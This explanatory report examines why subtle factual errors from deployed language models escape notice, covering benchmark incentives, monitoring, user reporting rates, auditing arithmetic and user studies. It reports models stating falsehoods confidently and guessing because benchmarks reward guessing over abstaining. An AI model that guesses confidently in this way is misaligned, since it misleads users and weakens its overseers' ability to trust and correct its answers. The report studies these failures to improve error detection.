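# Why subtle factual errors in deployed language models go undetected, and how monitoring and incident reporting are meant to catch them

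## What a subtle factual error is and how one gets corrected

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, after training on a very large amount of writing. Companies build these models into search engines, office software and customer support, where people ask them questions and often act on the answers, some of which are false. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*, and they have done a lot of work to explain hallucinations and make them rarer. Once a member of the public has received one, the more practical questions are whether anyone notices that it is false, whether someone who can fix the system hears about it, and how long that takes.

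A *subtle factual error* is a false statement that looks like a correct answer, so only outside knowledge or a check reveals it. By contrast, if a shop's support assistant replies with garbled characters or says that customers may return goods for 900 years, the customer sees at once that something is wrong. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the research, that early language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. Modern models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so that warning sign is mostly gone.

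How subtle an error is also depends on the reader. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, an error that anyone who can spell will catch. They also asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Hardly any reader who saw only one of those dates would know it was wrong.

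For example, a shop's support assistant, built on a language model, might tell customers that they have 60 days to return a purchase for a refund when they have only 30. The answer is polite, grammatical and on topic, and 60 days is a believable limit. A clerk who knows the policy would notice the mistake immediately, but a customer who asked because she didn't know the policy would have little reason to doubt the answer.

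Calling an answer wrong requires *ground truth*, an independently established correct answer to compare it with. In the refund example, the ground truth is the shop's current policy, but the choice of reference is not always so easy. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might not, because it is true. They propose specifying the reference, and the rule for which source takes precedence in a conflict, before judging any claim. If the shop's assistant had copied "60 days" from an old policy page, its answer would be faithful to that page but false under the current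 policy, and the customer would still have received a subtle factual error.

Some definitions also require a judge. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines a hallucination as a statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. That definition works in a laboratory but is hard to apply to a live support chat, where no expert is present to judge the statements.

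### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Georgia Tech have proposed one explanation. Its newest version, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has one part about how models learn and another about how developers score them.

The learning half concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that every document in the collection is true, and show that errors will appear all the same. Their argument runs through an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random plausible errors, and label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold,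 and invalid otherwise. A theorem then ties the two tasks together:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of falsehoods in the text the model generates. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday, wrong dates outnumber the right one by 364 to 1, so |V|/|E| is small too, and the right side is roughly twice the misclassification rate. Spelling follows patterns, so the labelling is accurate and the model seldom misspells. There is no such pattern in birthdays, and for people missing from the training data the labelling is close to chance. In one simplified setting, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

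The errors that survive are often subtle, partly because pretraining handles spelling, grammar and tone well but does badly on one-off details. Readers can judge spelling, grammar and tone at sight, but they would have to look up the details.

Later stages of training are supposed to remove such errors, but most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75%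 wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but makes nearly three times as many errors. If each error lost a point, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

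The arithmetic is hard to dispute, though OpenAI sells models and so has some interest in blaming the benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations alongside it. One is a mathematical proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input, and the other is evidence that human raters, whose preferences shape later training, favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI replies that errors are not inevitable because a model can always abstain. That is true, but few shops would keep an assistant that declined half its questions, so the pressure to answer would remain even if the benchmarks were reformed.

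A single shop's refund window is the kind of one-off fact that models learn poorly in pretraining, so a model without access to the policy would be guessing. The answer "60 days" could have come from such a guess, but it could also have come from the old policy page.

### From the error to the fix

Two organisations are involved in the shop's assistant. The *provider* develops the language model and serves it to other businesses. The *deployer*, here the shop, builds it into a product or workplace. The shop knows little about the model, and the provider probably doesn't know the shop's refund policy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners. One recurring complaint was that information is poorly shared,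 so a model's developer does not learn how people use it unless the deployer finds out and passes the news on.

Between the first wrong answer and a working repair lie eight steps. The dates below are as invented as the shop.

| Step | Date | The refund window |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The error occurs | 5 March | The assistant tells a customer, who bought a coat on 1 March, that she has 60 days |
| 2. Someone notices | 14 April | She brings the coat back on day 44 and the clerk refuses the refund |
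| 3. Someone reports | 16 April | She writes to the shop and quotes the assistant |
| 4. Someone sorts the report | 28 April | A manager recognises a fault in the assistant |
| 5. Someone reproduces the error | 1 May | An engineer gets the assistant to say "60 days" again |
| 6. Someone finds a cause | 5 May | The engineer works out where the figure came from |
| 7. Someone makes a fix | 7 May | The engineer changes the system |
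| 8. Someone checks the fix | 8 May | The assistant now answers "30 days", however the customer words the question |

*Detection delay* is the time from an error's first occurrence until someone who can act on it knows about it. The customer noticed the error on 14 April, but she could not repair the assistant, so the delay ended only when the manager understood her letter on 28 April, 54 days after the error first occurred. *Correction delay* is the time from the first occurrence to a working fix, which was 64 days, including ten days of engineering. Both figures assume that she was the first customer to hear the wrong number, which only a *log*, the stored record of each request, the answer and the state of the system at that moment, could confirm.

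A garbled answer reaches step 2 within seconds, but the refund error may never reach it. Nothing contradicts the error before day 31, so a customer who returns the coat for a refund on day 10, or who keeps it, never learns that the assistant misled her. The *noticing rate* is the share of errors that the people who receive them recognise as errors, and it could be very low for an error like this one.

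People don't report every error they notice. The customer may conclude that she misremembered, or may blame the clerk, who saw that the return was late but hadn't seen the chat. The *reporting rate* is the share of noticed errors that people report to the deployer, the provider or a public body. Staff may then misclassify a report, because a letter about a refused refund looks like an ordinary refund dispute. They may pay the customer as a goodwill gesture and close the case, which resolves her complaint but leaves the assistant unchanged. It also isn't always clear where to send a report. One participant in the NIST workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, and called the matter "unclear still".

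Engineers may dismiss a genuine report because they can't reproduce the error. The same question can produce different answers at different times, as it did with the three birthdays. If an engineer asks about refunds and the assistant answers "30 days", the engineer would naturally conclude that the customer was mistaken. Finding the cause of an error is even harder than reproducing it. Engineers look for the *root cause*, the factor whose removal would have prevented the error and would keep it from coming back. There may be more than one.

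The last two steps matter because correcting an error in one place can leave it in others. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an account of faults in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and runs, describes a programming mistake that was fixed in one place and turned up in eight others two days later, because an automated tool had repeated it. Similarly, a shop may correct its assistant's answer to "How long do I have to return this?" while the assistant still says 60 days to a customer who asks about gifts.

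The customer with the coat lost money, so hers was an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The customer who returned her coat on day 10 had a *near miss*, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". Laws draw the line in different places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven choices in setting up a reporting scheme. Hearing about a near miss would be more valuable to the shop, since it points to the same fault weeks before anyone loses money. But when the error is subtle, the person who had the near miss does not know that she had one.

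### Why ordinary alarms stay silent

Engineers who run online services use *monitoring* to find problems without waiting for someone to report them. For an AI system, monitoring means any measurement of its behaviour after it has gone into use. Engineers set alarms on the results. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers who keep large services running, recommends four basic measurements: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity.

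The refund answer passes all four. It arrives at normal speed, amid normal traffic, from a server with spare capacity. It doesn't count as a failure either, because the reply is well-formed and the server sends it with the code 200, which means success, rather than a code such as 500, which means a server fault. An answer of "30 days" would have produced the same readings. Google does class a success code with the wrong content as an error, and adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Such a test puts a question through the whole system as a customer would and examines the reply. For the shop, that means somebody has to think of testing the refund window and supply the right answer. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which covers whether the service is running consistently, from functionality monitoring, which covers whether the system still works as intended. The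 usual alarms belong to the first kind, and the refund error calls for the second.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call the two sorts of failure loud and silent. They study gateways, the software that passes requests between an application and several providers' models. In one of their silent failures, two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and saved the result, and the second save overwrote the first. The model answered from what was left of the conversation, and the alarms missed the fault because every request returned a 200, the status code for success. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they were running a test that scored how consistently the model kept to its assigned persona. They conclude that silent failures are the most severe, but their catalogue has only five cases, two of them silent, and both authors work for a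 company called Metriqual. It may matter more that the catalogue's category for faults in the model's own behaviour, including hallucination, is empty, because they could not find a single case with good enough evidence.

Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that had raised no useful alarm in a system with 4,286 automated tests. They went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. About 70% were found because a person read the output and thought something looked wrong. Wu selected cases that the tests had missed, which partly explains why the tests look so ineffective, and the 60-day case was a failing backup rather than a false statement. Only four of the 22 involved fabrication. In one, error messages leaked into the material that a model was summarising, and it produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform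 crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models) that had never happened. The reader who caught most of the 22 failures also owned the system and knew what it was supposed to produce, an advantage that the shop's customers do not have.

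## A calculation of how late and how selective user reports are

A company that relies on its users to report errors can estimate how long it will wait to hear about one. Suppose a system gives N answers a day, and a fraction p of them contain one particular error, such as the wrong refund window. The people who receive the error notice it with probability d (the noticing rate), and those who notice report it with probability r (the reporting rate). Then:

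expected reports per day = N × p × d × r

expected wait for the k-th report = k / (N × p × d × r)

In this illustrative calculation, a system gives a million answers a day and makes the same error in 1 of every 100,000, or ten times a day. If 10% of the people who receive the error notice it, and 2% of those who notice report it, then one person a day notices and there are 0.02 reports a day. The first report therefore takes 50 days on average, and the fifth takes 250. The fifth matters because staff may treat a single complaint as a one-off and look for a fault only after several similar ones.

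By day 50, the system has given the wrong answer to 500 people. That number is 1/(d × r), so it doesn't depend on traffic. A busier service receives a report of the error sooner, but only because it gives more people the wrong answer each day. The table keeps the ten errors a day and varies d and r.

| Noticing rate | Reporting rate | Average wait for first report | Average wait for fifth report | Wrong answers by the first report |
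|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2 days | 10 days | 20 |
| 10% | 2% | 50 days | 250 days | 500 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 200 days | 1,000 days | 2,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 500 days | 2,500 days | 5,000 |

The wait for a first report also varies a lot around its average. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none by day t is e^(−0.02t) when the average wait is 50 days. This chance is 37% at day 50 and 5% at day 150.

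A reporting rate of a few per cent, such as 2%, seems plausible, at least for busy professionals. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. In nine weeks the developers sent it about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. That isn't the reporting rate r, because it covers good answers as well as bad ones. An automated sentiment analysis classed about 7% of the messages, some 2,500, as negative. Even if every click was a thumbs down, that is about one click for every 13 negative messages, and clicking takes less effort than writing to a company. An engineer also learns little from a thumbs down about which statement was wrong. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that such feedback is sparse, noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer.

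Staff then have to find the relevant report among all the others. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 period, shows the share of ChatGPT responses with at least one major incorrect claim. It ranged from 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking to 22.0% for the older o3. At 4.8%, a million answers a day would include 48,000 with a major error of some kind. If users noticed and reported these errors at the same rates, they would send 96 reports a day, and about 4,800 other reports would have accumulated by the time the first one about the refund window arrived.

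### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that people notice an error immediately or never. The customer with the coat noticed after 40 days and wrote to the shop two days later. If every report took 42 days, the first would arrive around day 92 instead of day 50, after about 920 wrong answers.

The formula also uses averages, although people differ widely. Someone who is certain to notice the error and report it adds as much to the expected number of reports as 500 ordinary users, each of whom has a 0.2% chance of doing both. If one in 500 recipients were such an expert, the average wait for the first report would fall from 50 days to 25. For an error that ordinary users notice only 1% of the time, the expert adds as much as 5,000 of them. Wu, who caught most of the failures in a system that Wu also owned, was a reader of this kind. But experts have less reason to ask about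 things they already know. A clerk who could spot the wrong refund window would rarely need to ask the assistant about refunds.

Reports are not independent either. One customer may post about the error, and others who read the post may realise it happened to them too and report it. If these reports come on top of the usual ones, the first report still takes 50 days on average, but the fifth may follow within hours. If reports instead arrive in batches of ten but still average 0.02 a day over the long run, the company waits an average of 500 days for the first batch, rather than 50 for a first report.

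*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a real cluster of user messages. One of the first signs of trouble was an influx of puzzling emails to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails weren't complaints and didn't concern factual errors, but they show that messages can arrive together and reach people with the power to act without going through a feedback button.

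Publicity can change r. If news coverage raised the reporting rate from 2% to 20%, reports would rise tenfold even if the model made as many errors as before. A redesign that hid the feedback button would reduce reports in the same way. A company that doesn't know r therefore can't tell from the number of complaints whether its product is getting better or worse.

### Complaints over-represent obvious errors

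Even if users report all the errors they notice at the same rate, their complaints overrepresent obvious errors. Suppose that 90% of a system's errors are subtle and users notice 10% of those, while the other 10% are obvious and users notice 90% of them. Out of 10,000 errors, users notice 900 subtle ones and 900 obvious ones. If they report 2% of each, the company gets 18 reports about each kind, so half of the reports concern obvious errors, even though these are only 10% of all errors.

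| Update | Errors | Reports | Change in errors | Change in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 10,000 | 36 | – | – |
| Removes every obvious error | 9,000 | 18 | −10% | −50% |
| Removes half of the subtle errors | 5,500 | 27 | −45% | −25% |
| Makes the obvious errors subtle | 10,000 | 20 | none | −44% |

A company that judged these updates by complaints would pick the first, although the second removes four and a half times as many errors. The last update is the most worrying because complaints fall by nearly half even though it corrects no errors and only makes wrong answers more believable. A company could cause this unintentionally by making a model's writing more fluent.

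OpenAI's own results show how much the choice of sample can matter. *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law, but only 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the rate of factual errors for Luna, the smaller of two new models, fell by more than 60% on the high-stakes set but by only about 30% on the user-flagged one. For the larger model, Sol, it fell by roughly 60% on both. The sets differ in topic and difficulty as well as in how OpenAI collected them, so the gaps don't measure the selection effect alone. But the flagged set includes only conversations in which a user noticed a possible error, and OpenAI warns that it does not represent all traffic.

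Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). To predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, they took a uniform sample of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the results. They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused failures in the past. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The uniform sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7, little better than chance. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, answers that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use, but failures on the old prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Over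 all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the gap was narrower, with 20 correct against 16. The study tested prohibited content rather than facts, but a collection of past complaints about factual errors has the same weakness as the old prompts.

### Checking answers at random

An auditor could instead check randomly chosen answers. If a fraction p of answers contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen answers contain none is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the auditor needs to check roughly 3/p answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. This is about 300 answers if the error rate is 1%, and about 300,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. If each check took two minutes, the larger audit would take 10,000 hours.

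By the same rule, an auditor who checks 300 answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At a million answers a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 errors daily.

Testing before release has the same limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing. A test with 10,000 realistic questions would have about a 10% chance of including an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers. After release, the system in the example would make that error about ten times on the first day.

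*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) also arrives at about 300 audits for a 1% failure rate, but for models that scientists use in place of experiments. It adds that auditors must sample what the deployed process selects. In one task, a model was wrong on 4.8% of ordinary candidates, yet the candidates that the full process selected showed no failures. For the shop, this means sampling answers that customers received, because invented test questions could give an error rate far too high or far too low.

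In the 50-day example, the users together do the work of an auditor who checks N × d × r = 2,000 random answers a day and never makes a mistake. That much free checking is well worth using, but it favors obvious errors. If users notice 90% of obvious errors, the same formula gives the equivalent of 18,000 checks a day for those, compared with 2,000 for subtle ones. A competent auditor with the right reference finds both kinds in proportion to how often they occur.

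Very large audits are possible when a model does the checking. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. A single occurrence can look like noise, so they assumed that their procedure would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. With an allowance for up to ten new kinds, this assumption put the detection threshold at about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 conversations. An error that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would be expected to appear seven times in such a sample and could still go undetected.

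*Stratified sampling* reduces the number of checks an audit needs by checking a larger share of answers in some groups than in others. Suppose 20,000 of the million daily answers concern shop policies, and all ten errors are among them. The error rate in that group is 1 in 2,000, so 6,000 checks are enough instead of 300,000. To estimate errors across the whole service, the auditor weights each group by its size. If the auditor also checks 1,000 of the remaining 980,000 answers, each error found there counts as 980 errors in the estimate.

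The remedy is partial because someone has to guess where the errors are. If the guess is wrong, most of the errors are in the group that the auditor barely checks, and finding a single error there can change the whole estimate substantially. Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for very rare failures, but warn that it may not be enough when a new feature causes problems that old conversations don't bring out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which is about checking whether researchers understand work that AI has done for them, suggests that auditors can choose some cases because they look risky, but should choose a portion at random or by stratified sampling to track trends.

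### Estimating the errors that two checks both missed

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor recognises every error, which is optimistic when the errors are subtle. An auditor who catches only half of them has to check twice as many answers for the same result, and usually doesn't know what share they miss. A second, independent check of the same answers is one way to estimate that share.

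Ecologists call the method *capture-recapture* and use it to count animals. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the version for errors to the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose a text contains E errors, and two proofreaders catch fractions u and v of them. The first finds about a = uE errors and the second about b = vE. If they work independently, both find about c = uvE of the same ones. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c cancels the unknown fractions:

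E ≈ ab/c

Suppose two people check the same 10,000 answers. The first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second person caught 30 of the first person's 60, which suggests that they catch about half of all errors, so their 50 are probably about half of the total. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 errors in total. Together they found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. The estimated error rate is 1%, while the first person alone would have reported 0.6%.

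Klazar proves that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided that each proofreader's attention to every position in the text is independent. The proven bound is very conservative. With the catch rates in this example, it guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth with 95% probability only when there are more than 25,000 errors. The usual approximation is less conservative and gives a standard error of about 8 on the estimate of 100.

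Software engineers have used the method for decades to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). The paper also explains that false alarms inflate the estimate. If the second person wrongly flags 20 correct answers, the second list grows to 70 while the overlap stays at 30, and the estimate rises from 100 to 140.

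Subtle errors push the estimate the other way, making it too low. Suppose there are 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and each checker has an 80% chance of catching any easy error and a 10% chance of catching any hard one. Each checker finds about 80 easy errors and 10 hard ones, or 90 in all. About 64 easy errors and one hard error are found by both, so the overlap is 65. The formula estimates the total as 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125. Since the checkers have found 115 different errors, they would conclude that about 10 remain, when 85 do. The large overlap on easy errors makes both checkers look more thorough than they are. The estimate also leaves out any error that neither could ever catch, perhaps because both consult the same outdated policy page.

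Using models as the two checkers may make this worse. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant small errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or naming the wrong software library. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, repair the answers with and without simulated user feedback. Then they had it choose between a successful and a failed repair, both by a smaller model. It chose the successful repair 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, but only 72.2% when it had needed the feedback. Judges built on similar models probably share some of this weakness, though the experiment didn't compare two separate judges.

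Checkers who work differently make a better pair. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs, so a person and a model may well catch more together than two models would. The estimate can still be inaccurate, because if the person looks mainly for one kind of error and the model for another, the overlap shrinks and ab/c comes out too high. Planting known errors, as the benchmark also did, measures a checker's catch rate directly, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

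## Experiments and surveys on whether users notice and check errors

The 10% noticing rate in the 50-day example was an assumption. The real rate is hard to measure in a live service because users don't report errors they don't notice. Experimenters get around this by planting errors in a model's answers and counting how many the participants find.

### Noticing an error and naming it

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read an assistant's answer less carefully if it has first asked them clarifying questions, such as whether they would rather install a lock themselves or have someone do it. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Each decision came with three requirements, and the assistant replied in about 200 words. Two of the three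 replies each person received contained a planted error that broke one requirement. For example, when a smart lock had to be installed within a week, the assistant recommended one that took two weeks to arrive.

Participants marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote down what they would ask the assistant about them. The researchers counted an error as named if the participant's written request described it correctly. At the end of the session, they explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

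Participants who got no clarifying questions named the error in 38% of the faulty replies and said they had noticed it in 50%. For those who got questions, the figures were 30% and 40%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that clarifying questions make people miss more errors overall. However, participants who had answered questions spent less time reading the reply (55 seconds on average, against 81) and accepted more of the faulty replies unchanged (52%, against 39%). They also named only 23% of the errors in parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% of the errors elsewhere, perhaps because they felt those parts were already settled.

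The information in the faulty replies was accurate, including the lock's two-week delivery time. The recommendation was wrong only because of the deadline, which stayed on the screen next to the reply. Unlike the customer with the coat, participants had the information they needed to catch the error in front of them.

Before their main study, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot with 21 people. Each person saw one correct reply, one that broke a requirement, and one with a factual error that contradicted the reply's own source. Six people found the broken requirement, but only one found the factual error. The researchers then dropped factual errors from the main study because so few people would have found them that differences between the groups would have been hard to see. One in 21 is about 5%, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 24%. Still, the factual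 error in the pilot is closer to the refund error than the errors in the main study are, and the result suggests that people notice errors of that kind much less often than 40% or 50% of the time.

The main study is more useful for separating noticing from speaking up. The table divides its 360 faulty replies by what participants said afterwards.

| What the participant said | Faulty replies | Named the error | Kept the faulty paragraph |
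|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed this error | 162 | 72% | 24% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 1% | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 114 | 4% | 92% |

Across both groups, participants said they noticed 45% of the errors, and they named 72% of those. The 45% may be too high because participants answered after the researchers had explained the error, and some may have persuaded themselves that they had seen it. If only the errors that participants named count as noticed, the rate would be about 34%.

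The 72% is a poor guide to the reporting rate in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone whether anything needed changing and gave them a box to write in. Nobody had to find a contact address or decide whether a complaint was worth the trouble. The developers inside Google, who had to decide for themselves whether to click a thumb icon, did so on 0.6% of replies. In the earlier example with ten errors a day, the laboratory rates of 45% and 72% would produce about three reports a day. With the pilot's 5% noticing rate and a 2% reporting rate, the first report would arrive after about 105 days.

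People who only suspected a problem behaved almost exactly like those who had noticed nothing. They kept the faulty paragraph nine times out of ten and almost never described the error. A company that waits for complaints will hear very little from users who only suspect that an answer is wrong.

### Who checks, and what prompts them

Zheng's participants could find the error by rereading the requirements, but to find a factual error, people usually have to leave the chat and look something up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded when people did this. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong, and which three varied by participant. Participants could use a web search button on every question page or any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

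The wrong answers were good examples of subtle factual errors. The chatbot named Venezuela instead of Colombia as the South American country with the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. It also gave 2000 instead of 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Estonia did pass a law on internet access in 2000, but the law didn't describe access as a basic right.

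Most participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one non-AI website for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. General trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking, with participants who trusted chatbots more looking elsewhere less. Participants were also more likely to open non-AI websites when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether they checked it. Similarly, Zheng's participants who had answered clarifying questions spent no longer on faulty replies than on sound ones.

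Subtle errors give readers no extra reason to check, so the readers who do check them are mostly those who check out of habit.

Checking didn't always help, either. Participants who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think that many people saw the chatbot's answer first and stopped as soon as they found one source that agreed with it. They also cite five earlier experiments on false news, in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. But Yazan and colleagues' own questions were unusually hard to check, because they had taken the wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. A customer who looked up the shop's current refund policy would find the right answer immediately.

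People who generally used other AI tools gave more accurate answers, and the researchers suggest consulting such tools as a way to verify a chatbot. The evidence for that advice is weak, because a given person did no better on the questions where they used other tools more than usual. The habit may just be a sign of a more careful or more skilled user.

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. *Automation bias* is an older, related term for the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Yazan and colleagues found both overreliance and underreliance. Participants with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, while those who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot showed the opposite pattern. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues,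 in which people who answered medical questions with an AI assistant checked less and did worse than people without one. Web searches reduced the gap but didn't close it.

A chatbot's warm tone may also make users more likely to accept its errors. About half of Yazan's participants got a warm version that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. The result needs repeating, because the researchers tested many effects and warmth did not significantly change how often participants found the right answer. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its tone, and four of them said it put them off. If the effect is real, a friendlier tone could reduce complaints in the same way as more fluent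 writing.

### What readers go by when they do not check

A reader who doesn't look anything up has to judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes, and most participants would have struggled to answer the academic ones without help. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

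The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the selected questions, and participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment shows that a model's internal confidence can contain useful information about its errors that readers can't get from its ordinary explanations.

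In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested people whose jobs involved data analysis, and who should therefore be better at spotting errors in data. In the more relevant of two experiments, 90 participants rated ten statements that a chatbot had made about visitors to an online shop, four of which were wrong. In one, the chatbot said there were "over 2,000 times" as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the data showed 1,844 times as many. In another, it gave a figure for email's share of traffic from visitors aged 45 to 70 that was actually the share for visitors of all ages.

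One group saw only the statements. A second also saw the computer code behind them and its output. A third saw a plain summary of the analysis steps, with any errors marked in red. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), then rated the chatbot's overall reliability on a similar scale.

| What participants saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Chatbot's reliability |
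|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Statements with code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Statements with steps, errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 0.77 |

The people who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. They had no data to check against, so the wrong statements probably happened to sound more plausible. The second group had the evidence on the screen, and 25 of its 30 members had at least some coding experience, but on average they still rated the wrong statements near the midpoint of the scale. One of them said the statements mostly matched the code's output.

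The third group did far better, but only because the errors were already marked. Their ratings show that people believe a specific warning, not that they can find errors on their own. A real system would have to detect an error before marking it. Law and Li, who work for the company Adaptive Machines, were also testing their own technique.

The reliability ratings suggest that companies can't rely on customer satisfaction to reveal a chatbot's errors. The group with the code rated the chatbot 1.80 out of 3, although four of its ten statements were wrong. The group that saw only the statements rated it 1.37. In the other experiment, where all ten statements were correct, a similar group rated it 1.10. These were different people, and the gap may be due to chance, but readers without any evidence showed no sign of rating the chatbot lower when 40% of its statements were wrong.

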